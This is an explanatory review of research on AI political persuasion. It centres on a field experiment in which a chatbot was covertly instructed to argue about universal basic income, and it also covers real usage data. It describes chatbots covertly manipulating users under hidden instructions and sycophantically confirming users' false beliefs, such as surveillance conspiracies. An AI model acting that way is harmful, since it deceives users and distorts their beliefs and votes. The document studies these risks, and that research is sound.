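Velez and colleagues wanted to find out what would happen if a company quietly told its chatbot to take a political side, so they built their own chatbot platform and had American voters use it for about three months in the summer of 2026. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly tried to persuade some of them. Others had one conversation at the end in which it openly tried to persuade them, so the researchers could compare everyday and laboratory persuasion on the same issue and in the same group of people.

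### The assistant and the voters

The platform worked much like a commercial chatbot, with web search, file uploads, voice conversations and a phone app. It ran by default on DeepSeek V3.2, a fast and cheap Chinese model. Users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5 for harder tasks, and 28% did so at least once. The researchers asked people who already used another chatbot to have it summarize their preferences, and the new assistant was given this summary from the start.

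The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to complete weekly tasks, such as planning a trip, checking a political claim or looking up economic data. The tasks were meant to get people used to the assistant before it tried to persuade anyone. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

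The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- **Covert group (1,422 people):** the assistant had an extra instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- **Control group (1,106 people):** the assistant had no such instruction.
- **Overt group (632 people):** the assistant had no such instruction either, but in the final questionnaire a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

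Velez and colleagues picked basic income because they expected it to make persuasion easy. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. It also relates to many everyday subjects, such as jobs and household budgets. AI companies have a plausible motive for promoting it, since some people in the industry see it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

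Broadly, the assistant was instructed to mention basic income in passing when a conversation was already close to the subject, and to add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if there was no natural moment. A second model checked the remarks, and the software deleted closing paragraphs in which a remark seemed forced. Because most participants started out in favour of basic income, the assistant argued against it with 903 people and for it with 519.

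The eight weeks began on 5 August. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. In the final questionnaire, they rated three statements about basic income, had a short chat and rated the statements again. The overt group's chat was about basic income and everyone else's was about autumn. The first ratings measure the effect of covert persuasion, and the second ratings measure the effect of the overt conversation. About 81% of each group answered the questionnaire, for a total of 2,566 people.

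### How often the assistant raised basic income

People in the covert group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 each. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them, and 60% of the group encountered at least one mention over the eight weeks.

Arguments for basic income were easier to work into conversation than arguments against it. Among people whose assistant favoured the policy, 65% encountered a mention of it, and the average was 3.0 such conversations per person. When the assistant opposed it, the figures were 56% and 1.8. The opposing remarks were also weaker, since they often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts.

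In some mentions, the assistant did not argue for either side. The researchers had planned for the whole covert group to receive persuasion, but only 44% had a conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The average was 1.2 such conversations per person.

Exposure would have been lower still if the researchers had not intervened. They had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. On 9 September they added an economic news story to the daily digest that each user received. A week later they put suggested topics about economics and personal finance on the home page. All three groups got both features, and users could ignore them. Exposure almost doubled in the remaining three weeks. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching the same share of people at the earlier pace would have taken eleven more weeks.

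Most other political topics would have offered even fewer chances:

| Subject | Share of conversations on the platform |
|---|---|
| Everyday money and work | 4.5% |
| Economic problems | 1.8% |
| The 2026 midterm elections | 0.7% |
| The war in Iran | 0.7% |
| Immigration | 0.3% |
| Abortion | 0.04% |

At 65 conversations per person, eight weeks of use by about 40 people would include one conversation about abortion.

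A shortage of openings was only part of the problem, though. The researchers used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find messages that might lead the assistant to raise basic income. It found them in about 18 conversations per person, but the assistant mentioned the policy in only 11% of these. The first two factors in the earlier formula for everyday persuasion then look roughly like this:

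- Chance that a conversation has an opening: 18 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.28
- Chance that the assistant uses the opening: 0.11
- Chance of a mention in any conversation: 0.28 × 0.11 ≈ 0.03

This is close to the 3.4% in the chat logs. Many of the openings were probably poor, since the classifier flagged far more conversations than the 6% or so about money, work and the economy. Even so, the assistant did not use about nine in ten of them, so a less cautious operator could have reached more people even if users' topics stayed the same.

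Tests before the launch had suggested that the assistant would raise basic income much more often than it did. When the researchers ran the final instruction on the first messages of 100 earlier conversations, the assistant raised the topic in 30% of them if it was in favour and 23% if it was opposed. One likely reason the tests overestimated the rate is that some of the earlier conversations were paid tasks about politics and economics, which people seldom discussed when they could choose their own topics. The researchers had four weeks of their own users' chat logs and still overestimated exposure considerably, which suggests that such forecasts can be unreliable.

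### The effects of covert and overt persuasion

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion slightly towards the assistant's side, and one overt conversation moved it about ten times as far. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show the effect sizes reasonably consistent with the data.

| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in SD units | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
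| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on an imagined yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |

Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect with that of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate, which is also small.

The researchers also asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks. The difference between the covert group and the others ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, was never distinguishable from zero and did not clearly grow. This is weak evidence against the idea that small doses of persuasion add up over time. Each weekly estimate had a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04 SD, about as large as the whole effect at the end, so the surveys could have missed a slow rise. Also, nearly half of the people who ever encountered basic income first did so in the last three weeks.

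The tenfold difference is an average over two groups with very different results. People who had opposed basic income moved 0.057 SD towards it after covert persuasion and 0.22 SD after an overt conversation, about four times as far. People who had supported it moved 0.022 SD away from it after covert persuasion and 0.42 SD after an overt conversation, about nineteen times as far. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and the ratios are very uncertain because the estimates are so small. But they fit the chat logs, in which arguments against basic income were rarer and more hedged. How much weaker covert persuasion is may therefore depend on how easily an argument fits into conversations about other things.

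Trust in the assistant might also have mattered. People moved by 0.060 SD if they had trusted it before the persuasion began, compared with 0.021 SD for everyone else. Theories about familiar assistants predict a difference in this direction, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

### Splitting the tenfold gap

Part of the gap arose because many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. Among people who answered the final questionnaire, assignment to the covert group raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by this share gives the effect among the exposed:

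0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The researchers' own figure, calculated without rounding, is 0.068 SD. This is about a fifth of the 0.36 SD effect of the overt conversation, so the gap consists of two factors:

- Fewer people reached: 1 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2
- Less effect on those reached: 0.36 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 5.3
- Total: 2 × 5.3 ≈ 10.5

The larger factor is therefore the weaker effect on people who did encounter the argument. In their introduction, Velez and colleagues attribute the gap to how rarely persuasive conversations arise in ordinary use. These conversations were rare, but even if the assistant had made the same few remarks to everyone, and everyone had responded like the exposed group, the effect would have been only about 0.07 SD. Their discussion section covers both factors.

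The factor of five is uncertain. The confidence interval for the effect among the exposed runs from 0.000 to 0.136 SD, so the overt conversation could have been less than three times as effective as the covert remarks, or many times as effective. The estimate of 0.068 SD may also be too high, because some people counted as unexposed heard the assistant mention basic income neutrally or with hedging, which may have shifted their views a little.

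### Why the covert remarks persuaded less

Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention is a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation and 212 per overt one. The real difference is probably larger, because a chatbot that argues at length also supports its case in sentences that don't name the policy.

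It is hard to know how much a fourfold difference in length should matter. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study that pitted AI against debaters, attributes the AI's lead to fast replies full of information. But the AI kept about 70% of its effect with less than a fifth of the words. If the same pattern held here, 54 words should have had much more than a fifth of the effect of 212. However, the shortened replies in that study still added up to about 350 words per conversation, all about the issue. The first 50 words may do little by themselves, especially when the reader wanted help with something else.

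People in the covert group who heard the argument at all heard it in about 2.7 conversations on average (1.2 ÷ 0.44). At 54 words per conversation, that is about 150 words, or 70% of the amount in the overt chat, so the amount of text does not explain the gap very well. It may matter more that the words came in small pieces, weeks apart, inside answers about other things.

#### Delay

The overt group rated basic income immediately after the conversation, while people in the covert group may have rated it weeks after reading the assistant's last remark. An experiment the researchers ran during the first four weeks gives an idea of how much persuasion fades on this platform.

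In that experiment, half of the 4,423 enrolled participants had an assistant with a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health. The other half had one with an instruction to give a balanced account. The researchers then paid everyone to discuss social media with it. Attitudes on five questions moved 0.17 SD in the favourable direction (0.10 to 0.24), mostly because people agreed less with two statements about harm. The effect then faded:

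| Survey | Effect compared with the balanced assistant |
|---|---|
| Week 3, during the experiment | 0.17 SD |
| Week 6 | 0.10 SD |
| Weeks 8 to 11 | 0.06 to 0.08 SD |
| Final questionnaire, about nine weeks after the instructions ended | 0.03 SD |

About 60% of the effect remained after three weeks, and by the last measurement it was no longer distinguishable from zero. If the effect of a remark about basic income faded at the same rate, and people answered the final questionnaire three weeks after the typical remark, the immediate effect among those exposed would have been about 0.068 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.11 SD, still less than a third of the overt effect. On these assumptions, the tenfold gap would be the product of a factor of 2 for exposure, 1.7 for fading and roughly 3 for weaker remarks.

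In the main experiment, the effect was also larger for more recent openings. About 24% of respondents had a conversation with an opening for basic income within 24 hours of the final questionnaire. In this group, the intent-to-treat effect was 0.099 SD and the effect among the exposed was 0.14 SD, two-fifths of the overt effect. For openings within the last seven days, the effect among the exposed was 0.087 SD.

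The researchers warn against treating these figures as causal, though they look like evidence of fading. People who discussed money or work the day before a survey may differ from other people in how easily they change their minds. The assistant also did not take every opening. If it raised basic income in only about 11% of such conversations, as it did over the whole eight weeks, most people with a recent opening received no persuasive remark that day. Recent remarks alone would then be unlikely to explain an effect almost three times as large as in the full sample.

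#### Covertness

The social media experiment counts against the explanation that people are simply harder to persuade when they don't know that persuasion is happening. Its instruction was also hidden, but the effect was 0.17 SD, two and a half times the effect of the basic income remarks on participants exposed to them. The important difference seems to be that participants were already discussing social media, so the assistant could argue at length without changing the subject. The comparison is only rough, because the issues and comparison groups also differed and the researchers did not register the social media experiment in advance.

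The experiments with writing assistants support the same conclusion. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, the paper on the two experiments with 2,582 people described earlier, reports that participants' attitudes shifted even though most of them noticed neither the bias in the suggestions nor its influence on them. According to a Yale University press release, *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events can shift readers' social and political opinions even when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade. In all these cases, the slanted text was about the subject the person was working on or had asked about.

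Hiding persuasion can still weaken it indirectly. To avoid suspicion, an assistant has to keep its remarks short and pass up poor opportunities to persuade, much as the concealed chatbot in the book-shopping experiment had to tone down its sales pitch.

#### More openings without more persuasion

If the remarks changed people's views, those who encountered more of them might have shifted more. To test this, the researchers needed a measure of exposure that the treatment could not affect. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the persuasive instruction switched on and counted how often the assistant would have raised basic income.

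The prediction worked reasonably well. Over the eight weeks, the third of the covert group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. But the top third were no more persuaded, and a one-standard-deviation increase in predicted exposure changed the effect by −0.003 SD (interval −0.045 to 0.038).

Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the remarks did little to persuade those who received them. But the test could hardly have detected a benefit from repetition. If every persuasive conversation added the same amount, each would be worth about 0.034 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.028 SD. The top third should then have moved further than the bottom third by:

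(1.87 − 0.78) × 0.028 ≈ 0.03 SD

The two groups differ by about two standard deviations in predicted exposure, so this comes to about 0.015 SD per standard deviation of exposure, well inside the interval. The result rules out a steep increase with exposure but is consistent with either no increase or a proportional one. People with many openings may also have firmer views on economic policy.

### What users noticed

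Although the covert remarks were restrained, the covert group agreed more than the control group that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (0.12 points). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend (0.13 points) or to keep using it (0.14 points). These differences are small and barely statistically significant, with p-values of 0.049 after correction for the number of questions.

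The experiment found no detectable change in what people did or how much they trusted the assistant. The covert group sent about 4 fewer messages per person over the eight weeks, with an interval from 14 fewer to 6 more. But participants were paid to keep using the platform, so this does not show that ordinary users would have stayed.

People noticed overt persuasion much more than covert persuasion. They rated the overt conversation 1.55 SD higher than the chat about autumn for trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher for bias, compared with 0.13 and 0.12 SD for the covert one. Covert persuasion was therefore roughly a twelfth to a tenth as noticeable as overt persuasion, and it had about a tenth of the effect on opinions. By this rough comparison, hiding the persuasion did not make it less noticeable for a given change in opinion.

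The researchers also looked at whether a bolder assistant would put users off. They took 437 messages that the covert assistant had answered by mentioning basic income, and had DeepSeek V3.2 answer them with the overt instruction. A separate model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, then scored both versions. It scored the covert reply higher in 67% of cases, and in 80% of those where the overt reply also mentioned basic income. When the overt reply did not mention the policy, the scores were about the same. This suggests that arguing more heavily for basic income lowered the scores, but no users rated these replies.

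Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost. A chatbot may also persuade users less if they notice its bias, as happened when DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT opposed their party. But a company might accept a drop of 0.14 points in people's willingness to keep using its chatbot if it cared enough about the policy. Outside scrutiny could deter companies more. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors could regularly send it the same questions and look for changes.

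### Objections and limits

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into overtly persuasive conversations. Several features of the study could have made the covert effect larger or smaller than a real company's chatbot would have in everyday use:

| Feature of the study | Likely error in the covert effect | Reason |
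|---|---|---|
| Basic income as the issue | Too high | Few people have firm views on it, and many everyday subjects lead to it |
| Pay for ten conversations a week | Too high | Some people would have used the assistant less without it |
| Added economic news and suggested topics | Too high | They created openings |
| Brief remarks, at most one per conversation | Too low | A bolder company could argue more often and at greater length |
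| Written instruction only | Too low | A company could also train its model to persuade or steer it towards biased sources |
| Four weeks to get used to the assistant | Too low | Many people have used their own assistant for much longer |
| Consent form that mentioned persuasion | Too low | It may have put people on their guard |

Payment could also have lowered the effect. A participant who starts a tenth conversation on Sunday evening to earn $4 may not read the answer closely.

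#### The persuader's strength

The models could clearly persuade people when they had a whole conversation to do it. Before the study, the researchers ran an ordinary survey experiment with 1,000 people on Prolific, in which a single conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. They also cite Chen and colleagues, who found Claude models to be the most persuasive of those they tested. These results count against the objection that the assistant was just a poor persuader.

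These earlier results are larger than the 0.36 SD effect of the overt conversation in the main study. Using them as the benchmark would make the gap 16-fold or 24-fold instead of tenfold. The comparison within the main study is fairer because participants were randomly assigned to each kind of persuasion. But laboratory effects vary even for one policy, so there is no single effect to compare with everyday use.

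A more serious objection is that the instruction limited how often the assistant raised basic income and how much it could write, so the small effect partly reflects the researchers' choices. They reply that they tested many versions of the instruction to make the remarks as frequent as they could while still seeming natural, and that a pushier assistant would be easier to detect. This is reasonable for remarks that change the subject, but less convincing when the user has already raised the topic, because a long answer is then normal and an assistant can slant it without seeming pushy. The social media experiment was close to this situation, and its effect was half that of the overt conversation even though the instruction was hidden. So the claim in the paper's introduction that a company needs overt persuasion to have a meaningful effect goes further than the study's results.

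#### A single policy

The researchers measured opinion on one policy, which they chose because people's views on it should be easy to influence. They expect smaller effects on polarising issues and in prominent elections. They are probably right about an issue such as abortion, which hardly ever came up and on which many people have firm opinions.

A company could instead favour one political side across many subjects. Velez and colleagues reply that this would change many of the chatbot's answers and so give auditors more chances to notice. Their reply is about detection, and the experiment does not show how large the combined effect would be.

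The sample may also have affected the results. Of the participants, 52% were registered Democrats and 16% Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters in the three states. Participants were also more likely to have voted in 2022. Politically engaged people may be harder to persuade, but this should have affected both kinds of persuasion.

#### The consent form

Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. Warnings like this can greatly reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were told just before a political chat that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Their attitudes changed 48% less (37% to 60%) than those of people who weren't warned, a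 difference of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would take made no detectable further difference.

This complicates earlier evidence from shoppers and users of writing assistants that warnings have little effect. A person in an open political argument may find it easier to act on a warning by discounting the chatbot's claims.

People read the consent form weeks before the covert persuasion began, so it probably influenced them less than a warning just before a chat would have. All three groups also received the form. If it halved every effect, the effects without it would have been about 0.07 SD for covert persuasion and 0.7 SD for overt persuasion, which is still a tenfold gap. The form could explain the gap only if it reduced covert persuasion much more than overt persuasion, which seems unlikely because people can most easily resist a persuader they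 recognise.

#### An effect close to zero

The confidence interval for the covert effect just touches zero. The researchers had registered a one-sided test, which measures only movement towards the assistant's side, and it gave p = 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual threshold. The change in the imagined vote could easily be due to chance. It is therefore not certain that covert persuasion had any effect.

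The paper's main conclusion does not depend on this. Even at the top of its interval, 0.069 SD, the covert effect would be less than a fifth of the overt one. The evidence that the overt conversation was at least about five times as effective is stronger than the evidence that it was ten times as effective. The data are less reassuring about elections, because the interval for the imagined vote reaches 3.7 percentage points, enough to change the result of many close races. Velez and colleagues also acknowledge that even the small effect they measured could matter in a close election.

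#### The missing second questionnaire

The researchers had planned to question everyone again four weeks after the final questionnaire, but cancelled this when they saw how small the covert effect was. The paper lists the cancellation among six departures from the registered plan, along with the news stories and suggested topics added midway. Another departure was that they did not check whether their predictions of exposure worked until they had seen preliminary results, though the check used only chat logs.

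The cancellation is understandable for the covert effect, which would have been very hard to detect after another month, but it means nobody knows how long the overt effect lasted. In the follow-ups described earlier, 36% to 57% of a conversation's effect remained after about a month. At those rates, the overt effect would have fallen from 0.36 SD to between 0.13 and 0.21 SD.

A company could have its chatbot keep making covert remarks until election day, whereas the effect of a single overt conversation would fade once it ended. If continued remarks kept the covert effect at 0.034 SD, the overt effect would be only four to six times as large a month after the conversation.

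## Records of real chatbot use

The companies that run popular chatbots hold records of what millions of people discuss when no researcher has set a topic or paid them to take part. These records give an idea of how often a chatbot would have the chance to persuade someone, and they contain signs of influence that no operator planned, but they can't establish whether a chatbot changed anyone's mind.

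### How often politics comes up

The figures on political use quoted at the start come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week. The table shows roughly how many conversations each share represents in a sample of that size and in a hypothetical American service with a billion conversations a week.

| Kind of conversation | Share | In 250,000 | In a billion |
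|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 | 57.5 million |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 | 5.1 million |
| Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 | 100,000 |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 | 20,000 |

The first category is much wider than party politics and includes people who use Claude to follow the news, do policy research for work or study, or deal with government services. The last two shares are based on very few conversations. The sample contained about 25 requests for voting advice, so sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from roughly 0.006% to 0.015%.

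Political use also varies by week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The election share was about ten times what it had been in late September. This timing would suit a persuader, because the effect of a conversation on the day of the vote has almost no time to fade.

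People mostly wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Many voters know little about these contests, and experiments suggest that people with weak opinions are easier to persuade. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses other data that Anthropic publishes about its users, also found that people sought information more than recommendations and sought more of it near elections.

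A chatbot can persuade people even when they only ask for information. If someone asks where two candidates stand on housing, a biased chatbot can favor one through its choice of which votes and promises to mention, without recommending either. The 0.51% figure is therefore probably a better guide than the 0.01% figure to the number of opportunities for persuasion.

### How software sorts the conversations

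A set of 250,000 conversations is too large for people to read, so Anthropic used an in-house tool called Anthropic Insights. In most tools of this kind, a language model labels each conversation by comparing it with a written description of a category, and the researchers see only totals and summaries, which protects users' privacy.

Even a very accurate model can get a rare category badly wrong. Suppose that it catches all 25 genuine requests for voting advice but also mislabels one in every 10,000 other conversations:

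25 genuine requests + 250,000 × 0.0001 false ones ≈ 50 reported requests

Half of the reported requests would then be mislabelled. If the model instead missed half of the genuine requests and made no other errors, the true number would be double the reported one.

Topic labels also give little indication of how often a chatbot could have brought up politics. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, few people set out to discuss politics, but software flagged a possible opening to bring up basic income in over a quarter of conversations. A label based on the user's question also doesn't show whether the chatbot's answer was slanted.

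The number of conversations doesn't show how long they lasted. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through every race on his ballot with ChatGPT. In a count like Anthropic's, that discussion would count the same as a question about when the polls close.

### From conversations to voters

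A small share of conversations can involve a large share of users. If someone has ten conversations a week for four weeks, and each has a 0.51% chance of being about elections, the chance of at least one election conversation is:

1 − (1 − 0.0051)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

The real share of people who ask about elections would be lower than 18%, because some ask repeatedly and others never do. But it could easily be twenty times the share of conversations that are about elections.

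*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, reports a survey of 2,499 British adults in the four days after the general election of July 2024. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs before the vote. When the survey asked about sources of political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television. The wording of the question affects the result, and both figures are more than two years old.

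Among people who had used chatbots for politics, 87% thought the answers were accurate and 62% thought they were politically neutral. Forty-seven percent said chatbots had influenced their perspective, and 40% felt chatbots had influenced their intention to vote, mostly by encouraging them to vote. These self-reports are weak evidence of persuasion, because someone who learned a candidate's position may call that influence, while someone who absorbed a slanted account may report none, as many users of the biased writing assistants did.

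More recent evidence on voters is mostly anecdotal. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots to research minor races with little news coverage, compare candidates for governor or check viral claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the mayoral runoff. Claude gave her links to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman.

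That advice may have changed a vote, but the voter had chosen the goal. If a chatbot follows each user's priorities, its recommendations will favour different sides and partly cancel out. They won't cancel out if the operator favours one side. Suppose the invented service slants its answers to all 100,000 weekly requests the same way, and one person in twenty changes their vote as a result. This would change 5,000 votes a week. Spread over a whole country, those votes would hardly ever matter, but a few thousand can decide a close judicial race or ballot measure.

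### Chatbots compared with web search

People who ask a chatbot about politics would otherwise often have looked the answer up elsewhere, so the influence of everyday use depends partly on what it replaces. Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 1,147 people to use a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. Participants spent about 18 to 20 minutes researching two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost exactly the same amount. Both also moved about equally towards progressive views on the topics they had researched. Without the search group for comparison, readers might have attributed that shift to the chatbot.

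In a second trial, with 1,711 people, GPT-4o ran with its normal instructions, was told to persuade, or was told to support whatever the user already believed. The instructions made no detectable difference to how well people told true statements from false ones. Other experiments found large persuasive effects, and the measure used in this trial may have hidden similar ones. The persuasive chatbot argued for a side picked at random, so it would have pushed some people towards true statements and others towards false ones, and these effects could have cancelled out. The agreeable chatbot could have strengthened accurate beliefs in some people and mistaken ones in others, with the same result.

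### Influence that nobody instructed

A chatbot can also affect what people believe when its operator has no view to promote. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They searched for three kinds of risk:

- **Distorted beliefs:** the chatbot could give the user a false picture of reality, for example by confirming that neighbours are spying on them.
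- **Distorted value judgements:** the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking it whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions:** the user lets the chatbot make or carry out personal decisions, for example by sending a break-up message that it wrote.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the risk in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software grouped similar cases, and a model summarised each group so that the researchers did not have to read private chats.

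Sharma and colleagues checked both steps. The first step kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe. In the second, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The rates are still rough, because the scale has only four levels and a model that always confused moderate with severe would still be within one level.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for the other two were each between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day at the 0.076% rate. That rate is more than seven times the share of American conversations in which people asked Claude how to vote.

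The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with around 5% of those about society and culture or health. The rate was under 1% for conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

A severe rating means only that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs. The researchers therefore also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting something they had done on the chatbot's advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them and had ended relationships or sent angry messages as a result. Others had sent a message the chatbot drafted and immediately felt that it did not sound like them.

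Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But the figures could also overstate the chatbot's effect. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how many of these users would have reached the same beliefs through friends, online forums or their own reasoning. People already developing a delusion may also be especially likely to discuss it with a chatbot. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not check how long a belief lasted.

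### Ratings from users

People seem to like many of these conversations. The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share fell below average only when there were signs of a distorted value judgement or action, probably because these signs often included regret.

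Developers use human preferences to train chatbots, so if users reward answers that mislead them, training could unintentionally make such answers more common. The researchers tested part of this process using a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like and that developers use in training. They had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite harmful ones. Its choices neither raised nor lowered the share of harmful answers by much. The pressure from training may therefore be weaker than users' ratings suggest, though the preference model did not correct the problem either.

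In the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The increase may be due to new Claude models released at about that time, a change in who leaves ratings, or users' growing willingness to discuss personal troubles, but the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Agreement that strengthens a user's own beliefs

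Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was the most common mechanism by which users' beliefs became distorted. Usually, a user voiced a suspicion, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and the user treated its agreement as evidence for a larger claim. The chatbot seldom made up a falsehood itself. In one group of cases, this pattern continued for 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and ordinary events such as technical glitches were taken as proof of surveillance. In most groups of cases with distorted beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on. Conversations about moral judgements were steadier, with users repeatedly asking whether they were in the right.

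Long conversations may cause the escalation, but people with the strongest suspicions may also have the most to say. A longer conversation also gives the classifier more text in which to detect a problem.

Studies that compare agreeable chatbots with others give better evidence of cause. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that agreeable chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more often than human judges of the same situations did. People who used these chatbots became surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they trusted these chatbots more than less agreeable ones. The research mainly concerned personal disputes, and it is unclear whether political opinions would harden in the same way. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher who studies the effect, thinks they might,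 and told NPR that voters could come away "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

Johnson, the voter in West Virginia, had noticed the tendency and called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Knowing about it may not protect people much, since most warnings about bias helped little in the experiments on shopping and writing.

The same tendency makes it harder for an operator to move people towards a chosen view, as GPT-4o's retreats in Jiang and colleagues' experiment suggested. Chatbots can also stray from their instructions for other reasons. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which chatbots drifted noticeably from an assigned character within about eight turns.

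### Why averages can miss this influence

Reinforcement differs from the persuasion that most experiments measure because it has no common direction. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users rate rent control at 60 out of 100 and the other half at 40. After months of agreement, the first half has moved to 65 and the second to 35:

- Average before: (60 + 40) ÷ 2 = 50
- Average after: (65 + 35) ÷ 2 = 50

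Chatbot use could change everyone's opinion and widen the gap between two opposing sides from 20 points to 30, yet leave the average the same. Researchers who compared only the averages of users and non-users would find no effect. To detect the change, they would have to measure the spread of opinion, or whether people moved further in the direction they already leaned.

An average change can also be small even when a few people change a great deal. If one user in a thousand moved by 40 points and nobody else moved, the average would shift by 0.04 points, far too little for any of the experiments described so far to detect. The covert group in the eight-week experiment had 1,422 people, so it would probably have included only one or two such users.

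## Persuasion attempts outside the laboratory

Political campaigns, covert influence operations and one team of university researchers have used AI to try to persuade people who had not signed up for a study and were free to ignore the messages.

### The cost of persuading a voter

Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost a campaign to persuade a voter with a chatbot or a video advertisement. They combined results from survey experiments with the cost of finding an audience:

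cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who are persuaded

In their experiment on college fees for immigrants, both the chatbot and the teacher's video had raised support for the policy by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, they replaced the teacher's video with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, which persuaded at least as well as the chatbot.

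People watch advertisements less closely at home than in a paid study. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain for a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest, which reduced the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one viewer in 2,000. Campaign professionals put the price at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each, so persuading one voter would cost 2,000 × $0.05 = $100.

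To find out what a chatbot conversation costs, the researchers recruited people themselves. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, and got 55 conversations. With about 5 cents each for running the model, this came to $3.68 per conversation. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the total cost to $2.64. On Prolific, a conversation would cost about $2.39. The researchers assumed that each conversation would have the full 5-point effect:

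| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
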